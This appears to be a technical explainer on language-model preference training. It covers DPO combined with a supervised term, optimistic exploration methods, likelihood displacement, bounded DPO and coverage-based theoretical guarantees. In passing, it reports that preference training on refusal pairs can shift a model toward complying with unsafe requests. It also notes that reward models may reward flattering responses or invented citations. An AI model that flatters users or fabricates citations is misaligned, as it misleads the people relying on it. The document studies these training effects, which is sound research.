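An overestimated reward is much less dangerous when labelers can judge new responses. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain the principle of optimism, which is to act on the most favorable view of the world that the data allow. The policy earns a high reward if that view is right, and otherwise the new data reveal the mistake.

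The table of rewards for c shows how the reversed sign produces this behavior. All three rewards fit the comparison equally well, but the online loss is now lowest for the one with the *highest* SFT loss on a. This is the reward of 3, whose best policy answers c about 90% of the time. Labelers soon compare c with other answers and reject it, so the next fit lowers its reward. If c had been the best answer, they would have learned that from the same comparisons.

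Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, is a one-line change to online DPO. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed reference policy. A labeler compares them, and training minimizes the DPO loss plus α times the sum of log π(y|x) over the reference policy's responses y. This added term is the optimistic counterpart of the SFT term, with the reference policy as the calibration policy.

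They also show why sampling from the current policy may not be enough. In an example with only two responses, the reference policy rarely gives the better one, and online DPO can fail to learn that it is better because the policy almost never generates it. For any β below about 0.087, online DPO can remain at least 1/8 short of the best KL-regularized value for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. The probability of this does not shrink as β does.

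The guarantees for the two optimistic methods differ in strength. Cen and colleagues prove that the total shortfall of online VPO over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. But their bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the feature weights. When C is 1 and β is 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. Xie and colleagues' bound does not grow exponentially with 1/β and does not require a linear reward. It still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which they regard as unavoidable under the Bradley-Terry model.

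Li and Yan show that the methods themselves cause part of the trouble. In one of their examples, response a₀ has reward 1, two others have reward 0, and the calibration policy mostly answers a₀. Online VPO pushes the policy away from a₀ and toward the other two, whose rewards relative to a₀ are uncertain. It then draws both responses for the next comparison from this policy, so labelers keep comparing the two bad answers with each other and hardly ever see a₀. If rewards can range up to 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays at least 0.5 short of the optimum for about 11,000 rounds.

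XPO avoids this by drawing one response from a fixed reference policy, but if the reference nearly always gives a terrible answer, the current policy wins almost every comparison and labelers reveal little about which good answer is best. Li and Yan propose using the current policy as the calibration policy and comparing its responses with those of the previous policy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), a more recent theoretical work, also pairs the current policy with the previous one, but adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward.

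In experiments the gains from optimism have been small. Cen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with VPO for three rounds and measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. VPO scored 22.15% and DPO 22.19%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, VPO scored 7.61 and DPO 7.46. The DPO figures came from an earlier study. On summaries of forum posts, a larger exploration weight made the win rate swing more during training, but VPO eventually overtook online DPO.

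On the first of these tests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.35% with XPO and 27.33% with iterative DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by three or four points, so the difference could be chance. Li and colleagues later compared the methods on two models, using a reward model as the judge. VPO and XPO beat iterative DPO by 0.15 and 1.29 points on one model but lost to it by 1.50 and 0.71 points on the other.

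### Imitating winners while collecting new data

Some methods collect new responses in each round but still add an SFT loss with the offline sign. Cen and colleagues mention Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a method by Pang and colleagues that combines DPO with imitation to improve reasoning. If the online setting requires repulsion, such methods would seem to use the wrong sign.

The cautious methods conflict with the optimistic ones less than the formulas suggest, because the supervised term and the exploration term usually act on different responses. XPO's exploration term lowers the probability of responses from the reference policy, whether they won or lost. The argument for optimism doesn't require lowering the probability of winning responses as such. The terms do conflict when a reference response wins, since the supervised term raises its probability and the exploration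 term lowers it. Li and colleagues avoid this in their method by applying the exploration term only to rejected responses, so that preferred ones keep gaining probability.

Exploration is useful only if someone will judge the new responses. Once developers release the policy, no further comparisons correct its mistakes, so pessimism is the better choice for the last round of training, even if all the earlier rounds were optimistic.

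In reasoning tasks, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so there is little uncertainty about the reward of a chosen response, and imitating a correct solution is fairly safe. But imitation cannot supply solutions that the model never writes. Li and colleagues tested their exploration term on about 12,000 math problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in two attempts. After training with plain DPO, the model solved an average of 56.9% of the problems in three test sets within 16 attempts. With the exploration term, it solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. They did not compare against DPO with imitation, so the experiment supports exploration on hard problems but does not show that imitation hurts.

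Liu and colleagues' derivation assumes a fixed dataset, so it does not justify imitation in such a loop. They leave repeated data collection to future work and suggest combining RPO with a method that explores when gathering comparisons. One could, for example, train an optimistic policy to write responses for the labelers and a pessimistic one for release. In the toy problem, a loop that used RPO for both policies would drop c after the first round, and labelers would never judge whether it was the best answer.

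## What does the supervised term change during training, and how is it weighted?

A loss determines which policies are best, but training moves toward them in small steps and may stop well short. Each step changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a pair in which a beat b, the two losses contribute these steps:

DPO: βσ(−m) · [∇ log π(a|x) − ∇ log π(b|x)]

SFT on a: α · ∇ log π(a|x)

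The gradient ∇ log π(a|x) is the direction in which the log-probability of a rises fastest. The margin m, the implicit reward of a minus that of b, starts at zero and grows as the policy learns the preference. The coefficient α multiplies the SFT loss, and in the formula for RPO it equals ηβ.

Liu and colleagues point out that β changes only the size of DPO's step, while the SFT term changes its direction. This is exactly true for a single pair. Over a batch, β also changes the relative weight of each pair, but every DPO step is still a mixture of chosen-minus-rejected differences.

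### Three responses that move independently

In the toy problem, give each response its own logit, an adjustable score, and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient of log π(a) with respect to the three logits is (1 − π(a), −π(b), −π(c)). Subtracting the gradient of log π(b) leaves (1, −1, 0), so the two steps are

DPO: βσ(−m) · (1, −1, 0)

SFT on a: α · (1 − π(a), −π(b), −π(c)).

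DPO never changes the logit of c, but the SFT loss lowers it whenever c has any probability. At the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5), for example, the margin is infinite, so DPO's step is zero, while the SFT step is α · (0.5, 0, −0.5), which moves probability from c to a.

The probability of c can still change under DPO, because the three probabilities must add up to one. Its logarithm changes in proportion to π(b) − π(a), so c gains probability for as long as b is likelier than a. The policy (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) shows this. The table leaves out the weights βσ(−m) and α:

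| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| DPO step in the logits | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rate of change of log-probability under DPO | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| SFT step in the logits | 0.90 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Rate of change of log-probability under SFT | 1.26 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

Under DPO, the probability of c rises from 30% to a peak of 38%, when a and b are at 31% each, and then falls. The SFT loss also raises the probability of c slightly at first, even though it lowers c's logit, because it lowers b's logit twice as fast as c's. This rise is about an eighth as fast as under DPO.

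When the logits are independent, DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response a at a rate proportional to 1 − π(a) + π(b). This rate is never negative, so DPO cannot make a less likely. DPO also reaches the right answer in the toy problem, even though its loss is no lower at (1, 0, 0) than at (0.5, 0, 0.5). Starting from the reference policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), logit steps along (1, −1, 0) bring a to 99% by the time its logit has risen by 3.

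Noisy labels weaken this result. If labelers prefer response a to b only 62% of the time and β is 0.5, DPO stops when the probabilities of a, b and c are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which leaves c's probability almost unchanged. An SFT term would keep lowering c's logit because c is never among the chosen responses.

### Responses that share parameters

In a real network, each parameter affects many responses, and chosen responses do become less likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Under DPO alone, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell, and it fell further when the model had first been fine-tuned on those same solutions with supervised learning. With an SFT term in the loss, it rose from either starting point. The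 gap between correct and incorrect solutions kept growing in all four runs, so tracking only the gap would not have revealed the fall.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in two models of about 7 billion parameters. The log-probability of chosen responses declined steadily under DPO and ended notably higher under RPO. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, warns that DPO typically widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses by lowering the probability of the rejected response rather than raising that of the chosen one.

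One shared parameter is enough to reproduce the decline. Suppose a and b both hedge, b twice as much as a, while c does not hedge at all. Training can adjust only a hedging weight w, which adds w to the logit of a and 2w to the logit of b. The only way to widen the gap in a's favor is to lower w. With β at 0.5, this happens:

| Reduction in w | a | b | c | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.69 |
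| 1 | 50.7% | 18.7% | 30.6% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 36.0% | 4.9% | 59.1% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 18.1% | 0.9% | 81.0% | 0.20 |

The loss improves in every row, but by the last row the policy mostly gives an answer outside the preference pair. The chosen response, a, becomes less likely because the change that lowers the probability of b also lowers that of a, though by a smaller factor.

In the last row, DPO pushes w down with a force of 0.09 and an SFT loss on a pushes it up with a force of 0.80α, so any α above about 0.11 reverses the decline. But raising w also makes b more likely, and b's logit grows faster than a's. Pang and colleagues observed this side effect in their own model. After supervised training on the correct solutions alone, the incorrect solutions had become nearly as likely as the correct ones. The preference loss is therefore needed to separate the two responses, while the SFT loss keeps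 their combined probability from shifting to other responses.

Here the SFT term cannot raise *a* above about 51% at any value of *w*, even with pure imitation.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the decline in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They trace it to pairs whose two responses have similar hidden embeddings, the network's internal vector representations of text. An update against the rejected response then also lowers the probability of the chosen one, and the lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes".

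The same thing happened when a model was trained to refuse unsafe requests. Where both responses in a pair were refusals, probability moved from refusing to complying. Adding an SFT term helped, but removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar embeddings helped more. When the responses in a pair are near-duplicates, it may therefore be better to filter the data than to offset the preference loss with an SFT term.

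### One weight fades and the other does not

DPO's gradient weights the chosen response by βσ(−m), which shrinks as the policy learns the pair and the margin m grows. With β at 0.1, this weight is 0.05 at the start, 0.012 at a margin of 2 and 0.0007 at a margin of 5. The weight on the SFT loss stays at α throughout.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, regard this as a defect of the combined loss. The total weight on ∇ log π(a|x) is βσ(−m) + α, so the supervised part eventually dominates. They calculate that at the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, it outweighs the DPO part at least tenfold from the outset. The factor is twenty at a margin of zero. They expect the policy to overfit the chosen responses and drift far from the reference model, which DPO was supposed to prevent.

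The arithmetic is right for an SFT loss that sums over tokens. Pang and colleagues also use α = 1, but they divide the SFT loss by the response's length. For a 300-token response, their effective weight is 0.0033, one fifteenth of DPO's starting weight of 0.05.

It is not obviously bad for the SFT loss to dominate late in training. Once the policy has learned the comparisons, all that remains is to choose among the rewards that fit them, and in the derivation the supervised term makes that choice. But too large a weight can cause imitation to override the comparisons or lead the model to memorize the data. The SFT step shrinks on its own as the model becomes certain of every token in the chosen response, but for a long response this means memorizing it almost word for word.

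Cho and colleagues plotted the combined loss at four values of α for a pair whose chosen and rejected responses have reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At α = 0.01 and 0.1 the plot looks much like DPO's, at α = 1 it favors a higher probability for the chosen response, and at α = 10 the SFT loss dominates. All four losses have the same minimum, where the chosen response has probability one. The plots show how strongly the SFT term pushes the model toward that minimum, which matters because real training stops before reaching it.

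In another experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable. With an SFT term at α = 1, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100% and that of the rejected ones approached 0%. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, this model produced a long string of meaningless fractions.

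The run made a hundred passes over 640 examples, enough for a model to memorize them under almost any imitation loss, so it is a poor guide to ordinary training, which makes one to three passes. The reported divergence from the reference model was slightly lower with the SFT term (347) than without it (372), so the SFT term is unlikely to be the main cause of the drift.

### Bounding the rejected response instead

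Cho and colleagues propose a different remedy, Bounded DPO or BDPO, which has no SFT term. In the DPO loss, they replace the rejected response's probability under the policy with a mixture:

π_mix(b|x) = λπ(b|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(b|x), with λ between 0 and 1.

The mixture's probability of b is always at least (1 − λ)π_ref(b|x), however unlikely the policy makes b. Once b is rare, making it rarer barely reduces the loss, so reducing the loss much further requires making a more likely. In the toy problem with λ and β both at 0.5, the BDPO loss is 0.39 for (1, 0, 0), 0.51 for (0.5, 0, 0.5) and 1.75 for (0.01, 0, 0.99). The DPO loss is zero for all three.

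For a single pair, the best policy provably always gives the chosen response. If the loss never rises during training, the chosen response's probability stays at least 1 − λ times its reference probability. This guarantee is weaker with many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

Another of their arguments for BDPO, that DPO's updates become unstable as b becomes rare, is less convincing. They base it on the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to π(b|x), which contains 1/π(b|x) and so grows without limit as π(b|x) shrinks. But training adjusts the network's logits, and a change in b's logit changes π(b|x) by an amount proportional to π(b|x), which cancels the 1/π(b|x). DPO's step in the logits is βσ(−m) · (1, −1, 0), so no entry can exceed β in size.

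They compared the methods on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The scores are percentages:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus SFT, α = 1 | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

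BDPO came first in every column, but each figure comes from a single training run. On the larger model, it leads DPO plus SFT by 0.75 points, or about four of the 541 prompts. The comparison also favored BDPO because Cho and colleagues tried several values of λ on these same benchmarks, where 0.5 did best, but kept α at 1 for DPO plus SFT. They did this even though they argue that the results of DPO plus SFT depend heavily on α.

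### Which responses to imitate

The derivation allows any baseline policy, but the guarantee Liu and colleagues prove requires the comparison data to cover that policy. The chosen responses are the natural baseline because each one appears in a comparison. Liu and colleagues also mention the initial model's own responses as an option.

The argument from pessimism may not justify imitating excellent demonstrations from another dataset, because the comparisons may not cover them. Imitating them may still work well, but the reason would be their quality.

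A chosen response was preferred to only one other response, so it may be the better of two bad answers, and the SFT loss still raises its probability. Pang and colleagues largely avoid this in mathematics by sampling 30 solutions per problem from the current model and treating a solution as chosen only if its final answer is correct. They also add a human-written solution to the chosen set, so that there is one to train on even when the model never solved the problem.

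The source of the winning text also matters. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on human-written solutions, the log-probability of the model's own correct solutions barely increased. Training on its own correct solutions reinforces the way the model already reasons, whereas human solutions may teach it a different way.

### Summing over tokens or averaging

The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Many implementations instead divide the SFT loss by the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues do this in their math, reasoning and coding experiments to balance short and long responses. This makes reported weights hard to compare, because converting between the summed and averaged losses depends on response length.

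For a chosen response of 300 tokens, a weight of 1 on the averaged loss equals a weight of 1/300, or about 0.0033, on the summed loss. The averaged-loss weight of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues use in their reasoning runs equals about 0.00067 on the summed loss. A weight of 0.005 on the summed loss equals 1.5 on the averaged loss. For a response of 30 tokens, the same averaged weights equal summed weights ten times larger.

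The SFT weight Liu and colleagues used for their chat models is harder to determine. The text gives η = 0.005, and the formula weights the SFT loss by ηβ. But the tables of training settings omit β and list an "eta" of 0.01 for one chat model, 0.05 for the other and 0.5 for the reasoning runs. These are probably mislabeled β values. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which collects settings for reproducing published methods in TRL, treats the 0.01 as β.

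Uploaded models offer some support for this. The upload history of ZHLiu627's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, apparently the work of first author Zhihan Liu, includes a version labeled with a β of 0.01 and an η of 0.001. Another upload from the same account, *zephyr-7b-rdpo-full-eta0.005-beta0.1*, combines the published η of 0.005 with a β of 0.1. The labels list η and β separately, but they don't show whether the training code multiplied the two.

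The table lists both possibilities for the first chat model. The "eta" entries are assumed to be values of β. The last column gives the margin at which DPO's weight falls to the SFT weight.

| Setting, for a 300-token response | SFT weight on the summed loss | DPO weight at the start (β/2) | Margin at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues: 1 per token, β = 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
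| Liu and colleagues, reasoning: 0.2 per token, β = 0.5 | 0.00067 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, chat: ηβ, with β = 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 5.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, chat: η alone, with β = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the supervised term starts as a small correction. With the settings of Pang and colleagues, its weight exceeds DPO's weight on a pair only when the policy's implicit reward gives the recorded choice a probability above 97%. In the last row, the two weights are equal at the first step, and the supervised weight is larger after that. The two versions of the chat setting differ by a factor of 100, so copying "0.005" without knowing what it multiplies could produce a very different training run.

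Pang and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 for the supervised term in the first round of training and kept the best one for all later experiments. Liu and colleagues chose their weight by comparing candidates on held-out preference data that they did not reuse for evaluation.

The derivation still applies when each response's loss is divided by its length, but to an objective that gives more weight to prompts with short chosen responses. This is because averaging has the same effect as drawing short responses more often, and the derivation works for any distribution of prompts and any baseline.

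Some recipes also divide the log-ratios in the DPO loss by length, including the one for the open model Tülu 3, according to Hugging Face. The length of 300 then divides both terms and cancels when their weights are compared. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the SFT weight on the chosen response would start at twenty times the DPO weight instead of a fifteenth of it. A value of α that works well with ordinary DPO can therefore be far too large for the length-normalized version, unless β is also larger.

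### DPO-Positive, CPO and ORPO

Several other methods use a preference loss and some pressure toward the chosen response. DPO-Positive, or DPOP, puts the pressure inside the preference loss:

−log σ(m − λ · max(0, −β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)))).

DPOP resembles offline VPO, but the two behave differently in the toy problem. DPOP's penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference policy. At (0.5, 0, 0.5), the chosen response is more likely than its reference probability of 0.45, so there is no penalty. At (0.01, 0, 0.99), the penalty applies, but it is finite and the margin is infinite, so the loss is still zero. DPOP therefore does not break the tie between good and bad policies, and the derivation from pessimism does not cover DPOP.

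Cho and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a small experiment with four prompts and four responses each, two of which were never compared. DPOP stopped the chosen responses from becoming less likely but hardly raised their probability, and like DPO it failed to suppress some of the uncompared responses. DPO plus SFT and BDPO both behaved as intended.

Contrastive Preference Optimization, or CPO, is a method for machine translation. It drops the reference policy from the DPO loss and adds an SFT term:

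−log σ(β log π(a|x) − β log π(b|x)) − α log π(a|x).

The derivation covers the CPO loss if the reference policy gives every possible text up to some maximum length the same probability. The reference terms in the DPO loss then cancel, and RPO becomes CPO. This is an odd reference policy to use, because the implied KL penalty pulls the model toward random text. Hugging Face lists settings of α = 1 and β = 0.1 for CPO, which correspond to η = 10 if the SFT loss is a sum. At that value, the SFT loss is the main thing keeping the output sensible.

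Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, or ORPO, also has no reference policy. It starts from the ordinary SFT loss and adds

−λ log σ(log odds(a) − log odds(b)), where odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y))

and p(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in response y. Hugging Face lists a λ of 0.1, so ORPO is mainly supervised fine-tuning with a modest preference term, whereas RPO is mainly preference training with a modest supervised term. The derivation does not cover ORPO. It needs a preference loss on differences between rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref), and the log odds of an averaged token probability do not have this form.

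### Software and released models

The SFT term adds almost no computation, because DPO already calculates the log-probability of every chosen response. Cho and colleagues trained their smaller model on UltraFeedback in 6 hours and 10 minutes with DPO alone, and in 6 hours and 12 minutes with the SFT term added.

TRL lets users list several losses and give each a weight. Listing "sigmoid", the library's name for the DPO loss, with "sft" produces the combined loss, and both weights are 1 by default. Earlier versions had a separate setting for this, rpo_alpha, which is not in the current list of settings. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for those versions describes the result as an SFT loss on the chosen responses together with a weighted DPO loss.

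The training library Swift still documents rpo_alpha and recommends mixing in some SFT loss to stabilize training. It also recommends fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO. Neither library's instructions for the option mention uncertain rewards, so many developers probably use the SFT term just to stabilize training.

For the method of Liu and colleagues, Hugging Face's TRL manual suggests a weight of 1 on the preference loss and 0.005 on the SFT loss, with β at 0.01. TRL doesn't multiply the 0.005 by β. The manual defines the "sft" loss as the negative log-likelihood but doesn't specify whether TRL sums or averages it over tokens. If TRL averages it, the effective weight on the summed loss for a 300-token response is about 0.000017, a third of what the published formula gives. TRL records the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses during training, so users can check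 whether a given weight keeps those of the chosen responses from falling.

The combination has also been used to train a large released language model, Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues cite its technical report among works that add an SFT loss to DPO because DPO alone does not raise the probability of the chosen responses enough.

In multimodal training, where models handle images as well as text, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) combines three losses. Hugging Face gives their weights as 0.8 for DPO, 0.2 for a loss called BCO and 1.0 for SFT. BCO trains a classifier to label chosen responses 1 and rejected responses 0. MPO's developers used the combined loss to train InternVL2-8B-MPO, which answers questions about images.

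The derivation covers the DPO and SFT parts of MPO but not the BCO classifier. BCO classifies each response separately, so its result depends on the absolute level of the rewards, not only on their differences.

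## What does the theory guarantee?

Liu and colleagues prove that their method finds a policy whose average true reward is not far below that of any policy the comparisons cover well. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. They first prove this for the maximin objective, which picks the policy with the best worst case, and then extend the result to the combined loss.

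### The theorem

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy's responses, with no KL penalty subtracted. Let π̂ be the policy that solves the maximin objective, and let π be any policy we want to compare it with. The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of reward functions over which the method searches, that all rewards in this class lie between 0 and R, and that a coverage coefficient C is finite. It prescribes the weights

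β = 1/√N and η = √24 · ι / ((1 + e^R)² · √N).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√N).

The quantity ι measures the complexity of the reward class. It equals √log(M/δ), where M is the length of the shortest finite list of rewards such that every reward in the class is within ε of a single listed reward on all prompts and responses. The theorem sets ε to 1/(6(1 + e^R)N). A richer class needs a longer list, which makes the bound larger.

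The KL term appears because training penalizes a policy for moving away from the reference, while J does not. A comparison policy that differs greatly from the reference is therefore harder to match.

Neither β nor η depends on π, and the bound holds for all comparison policies at once, so nobody has to identify the right one in advance. The learned policy does nearly as well as the policy with the best trade-off between high reward and good coverage.

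### What the coverage coefficient measures

C is the largest value of a ratio over all rewards r in the class, or zero if no ratio is positive. Both parts of the ratio measure how wrong r is about the difference in reward between two responses. The numerator is the average amount by which r undervalues the comparison policy's responses relative to the baseline's. The denominator is r's root-mean-square error on pairs from the data distribution. If C is small, a reward that is accurate on the data cannot badly undervalue the comparison policy relative to the baseline.

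In the toy problem, the data compare only a and b, and the baseline always answers a. C is 0 for a policy that always answers a and 1 for one that always answers b. For any policy that sometimes answers c, C is infinite if some reward in the class has the correct gap between a and b but undervalues c, and the theorem then does not guarantee matching that policy. If 1% of the comparisons are instead between c and a, and the rest between a and b, C is 10 for a policy that always answers c, because a reward can be wrong about c and still have a small error on the data.

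The learned policy π̂ does not appear in C, so the data have to cover only the comparison policy and the baseline. Methods without pessimism, by contrast, typically need data that cover every policy they might choose, as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) explains.

The coefficient C comes from *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues bound C by a density ratio, the largest factor by which a pair of responses is more likely when one comes from the comparison policy and the other from the baseline than it is in the data. The argument of Zhan and colleagues gives a tighter bound, the square root of this ratio. In the example with c, the ratio is 100 (ignoring the order of responses in a pair) and C is exactly its square root, 10.

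If labelers compare two independent samples from the same model, using the chosen responses as the baseline increases the ratio by at most a factor of two. Each comparison has two samples and one winner, so even a response that always wins is at most twice as common among the winners as among the samples.

Density ratios for long texts can be very large. If a comparison policy makes every token of a 300-token response 10% more likely than the model that generated the data does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1^300, or about 2.6 trillion. If each token is 1% more likely, the ratio is about 20. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites a training run in which the average ratio between the trained policy and the initial one exceeded e^25, about 72 billion.

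C can be much smaller than these ratios suggest, because a reward model generalizes. If it learns from some responses that people dislike invented citations, it can also penalize them in responses outside its training data. But if the class of reward models contains every possible reward function, data about one response gives no information about the others, and C can reach the square root of the density ratio.

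Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that, when the dataset size N is large enough, every offline method has a worst-case shortfall of at least a constant times √((ρ − 1)/N), where ρ bounds the density ratio between the best policy and the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also proves a coverage-dependent lower bound for offline preference methods.

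### Why the learned policy needs no coverage

Write A(π, r) for the average reward of π minus that of the baseline, both under reward r. Dividing the maximin objective by η gives each policy the score

S(π) = min over r of { A(π, r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + L(r)/η },

where L(r) is the average preference loss. The learned policy π̂ has the highest score.

The score of π̂ is a minimum over the whole class, which includes the true reward r*. It therefore cannot exceed the value at r*:

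S(π̂) ≤ A(π̂, r*) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) + L(r*)/η.

The score of π̂ is also at least as high as that of the comparison policy. Let r now stand for the reward that is worst for π. Combining the two inequalities and dropping a KL term that only helps gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [A(π, r*) − A(π, r)] + [L(r*) − L(r)]/η + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The right-hand side has no term for reward error on π̂'s responses. The score of π̂ is already calculated with worst-case rewards for those responses, so inflated rewards cannot raise it. The remaining risk is undervaluing the comparison policy, and the data limit that risk.

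Let Δ be the root-mean-square error of r on the data. By the definition of C, the first bracket is at most CΔ. For the second, a standard result on maximum likelihood implies that a reward that predicts the choices badly usually has a higher loss than the true reward. Sampling noise can hide this only up to a point:

L(r*) − L(r) ≤ −2κ²Δ² + 3ι²/N.

The constant κ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function σ, which turns errors in rewards into errors in predicted choices. The shortfall is therefore at most

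CΔ − (2κ²/η)Δ² + 3ι²/(ηN) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The harm from an error on the data can grow in proportion to Δ, but the evidence against the error grows with Δ². The sum of the first two terms is largest at Δ = Cη/(4κ²), where it equals C²η/(8κ²), so the guarantee contains the square of C.

More caution, meaning a larger η, increases C²η/(8κ²) because the worst case can include rewards that fit less well. It decreases 3ι²/(ηN), the allowance for noise. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so do both terms, and setting β to 1/√N gives the KL term the same rate. (The end of the published proof omits the factor (1 + e^R)² from η, but the theorem includes it, and the bound requires it.)

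The bound contains C² partly because η is chosen without knowing C. If C were known, dividing η by C would change C² + 1 in the bound to 2C. For C = 10, this would reduce the factor from 101 to 20. The cut-off method of Zhan and colleagues has a bound proportional to C and doesn't require C to be known, but its search for a policy is computationally hard in general.

The proof uses the assumption that the class contains the true reward r* when it compares the score of π̂ with its value at r*. If the reward models in the class cannot distinguish real citations from invented ones, even the least favorable reward scores an invented citation as highly as a real one, so the worst case includes no penalty for inventing citations. A larger class makes the assumption more plausible but increases ι and can increase C.

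Even when the assumption holds, the "true" reward is only the one that explains the labelers' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. If labelers consistently prefer flattering responses, those responses score higher under this reward, and the theorem guarantees good performance only as measured by it.

### The bound in numbers

Take 60,000 comparisons, about one for each prompt in UltraFeedback, with R = 1, C = 2, ι = 5 and a KL divergence of 1. The bound is 0.87 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Since no policy can fall short by more than 1, this is barely informative. To bring the bound down to 0.1 would take about 4.5 million comparisons. The table changes one quantity at a time:

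| Setting | Bound as published | Bound with the exact slope |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1, C = 2, ι = 5, KL = 1 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| C = 0 (comparison policy is the baseline) | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| C = 10 | 17.5 | 6.4 |
| ι = 119 | 20.6 | 7.6 |
| KL = 100 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| R = 2 | 4.4 | 0.60 |
| R = 5 | 1,395 | 9.4 |

The last column corrects a loose step in the proof, which uses 1/(1 + e^R)² for κ. The smallest slope of σ between −R and R is e^R/(1 + e^R)², which is e^R times larger. Using this exact value and raising η by the same factor tightens the bound considerably, though it is still useless at R = 5. A related proof in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) has 3 + e^R where Liu and colleagues have (1 + e^R)², which is consistent with this correction.

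A range of 1 is itself unrealistic, because under the Bradley-Terry model it means people prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73% of the time. At R = 5 they prefer it 99.3% of the time, which is closer to what one would expect when comparing a correct answer with nonsense. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that near-certain preferences are common in practice and make such bounds vacuous.

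They attribute the exponential factor to the flat ends of σ. Raising a reward gap from 0 to 1 raises the preferred response's win rate by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about one. It is therefore hard to estimate the size of a gap from comparisons that one response nearly always wins. Chen and colleagues avoid the exponential factor in the online setting by regularly updating the policy that supplies the second response, which keeps the two responses closer in quality. Their result disproved a conjecture by Xie and colleagues that no method could avoid the factor. The pairs in a fixed dataset can't be updated this way, but its builders can include pairs of similar quality from the start.

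The value ι = 5 is also optimistic. With δ = 0.05, it allows a list of about e^22 rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, log M grows by roughly 14 per feature at this precision, so ι = 5 corresponds to one or two features. The table's ι of 119 corresponds to about a thousand features, still far fewer than the number of parameters in a language model.

A practitioner cannot use the theorem to predict how good a trained model will be, because C depends on the unknown true reward and a worst-case bound may be far above the actual shortfall. A bound of 1,395 is not evidence that the method fails, and a low bound for RPO does not show that DPO would do worse on the same data.

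The theorem is more useful as a guide to what matters. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the bound, but this helps only if the new comparisons come from a distribution that covers good responses. A million comparisons between mediocre answers leave C infinite for a policy whose answers are much better, unless the reward model can generalize to those better answers. The row with C = 0 implies that if the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the learned policy should be at most slightly worse than a perfect imitation of them.

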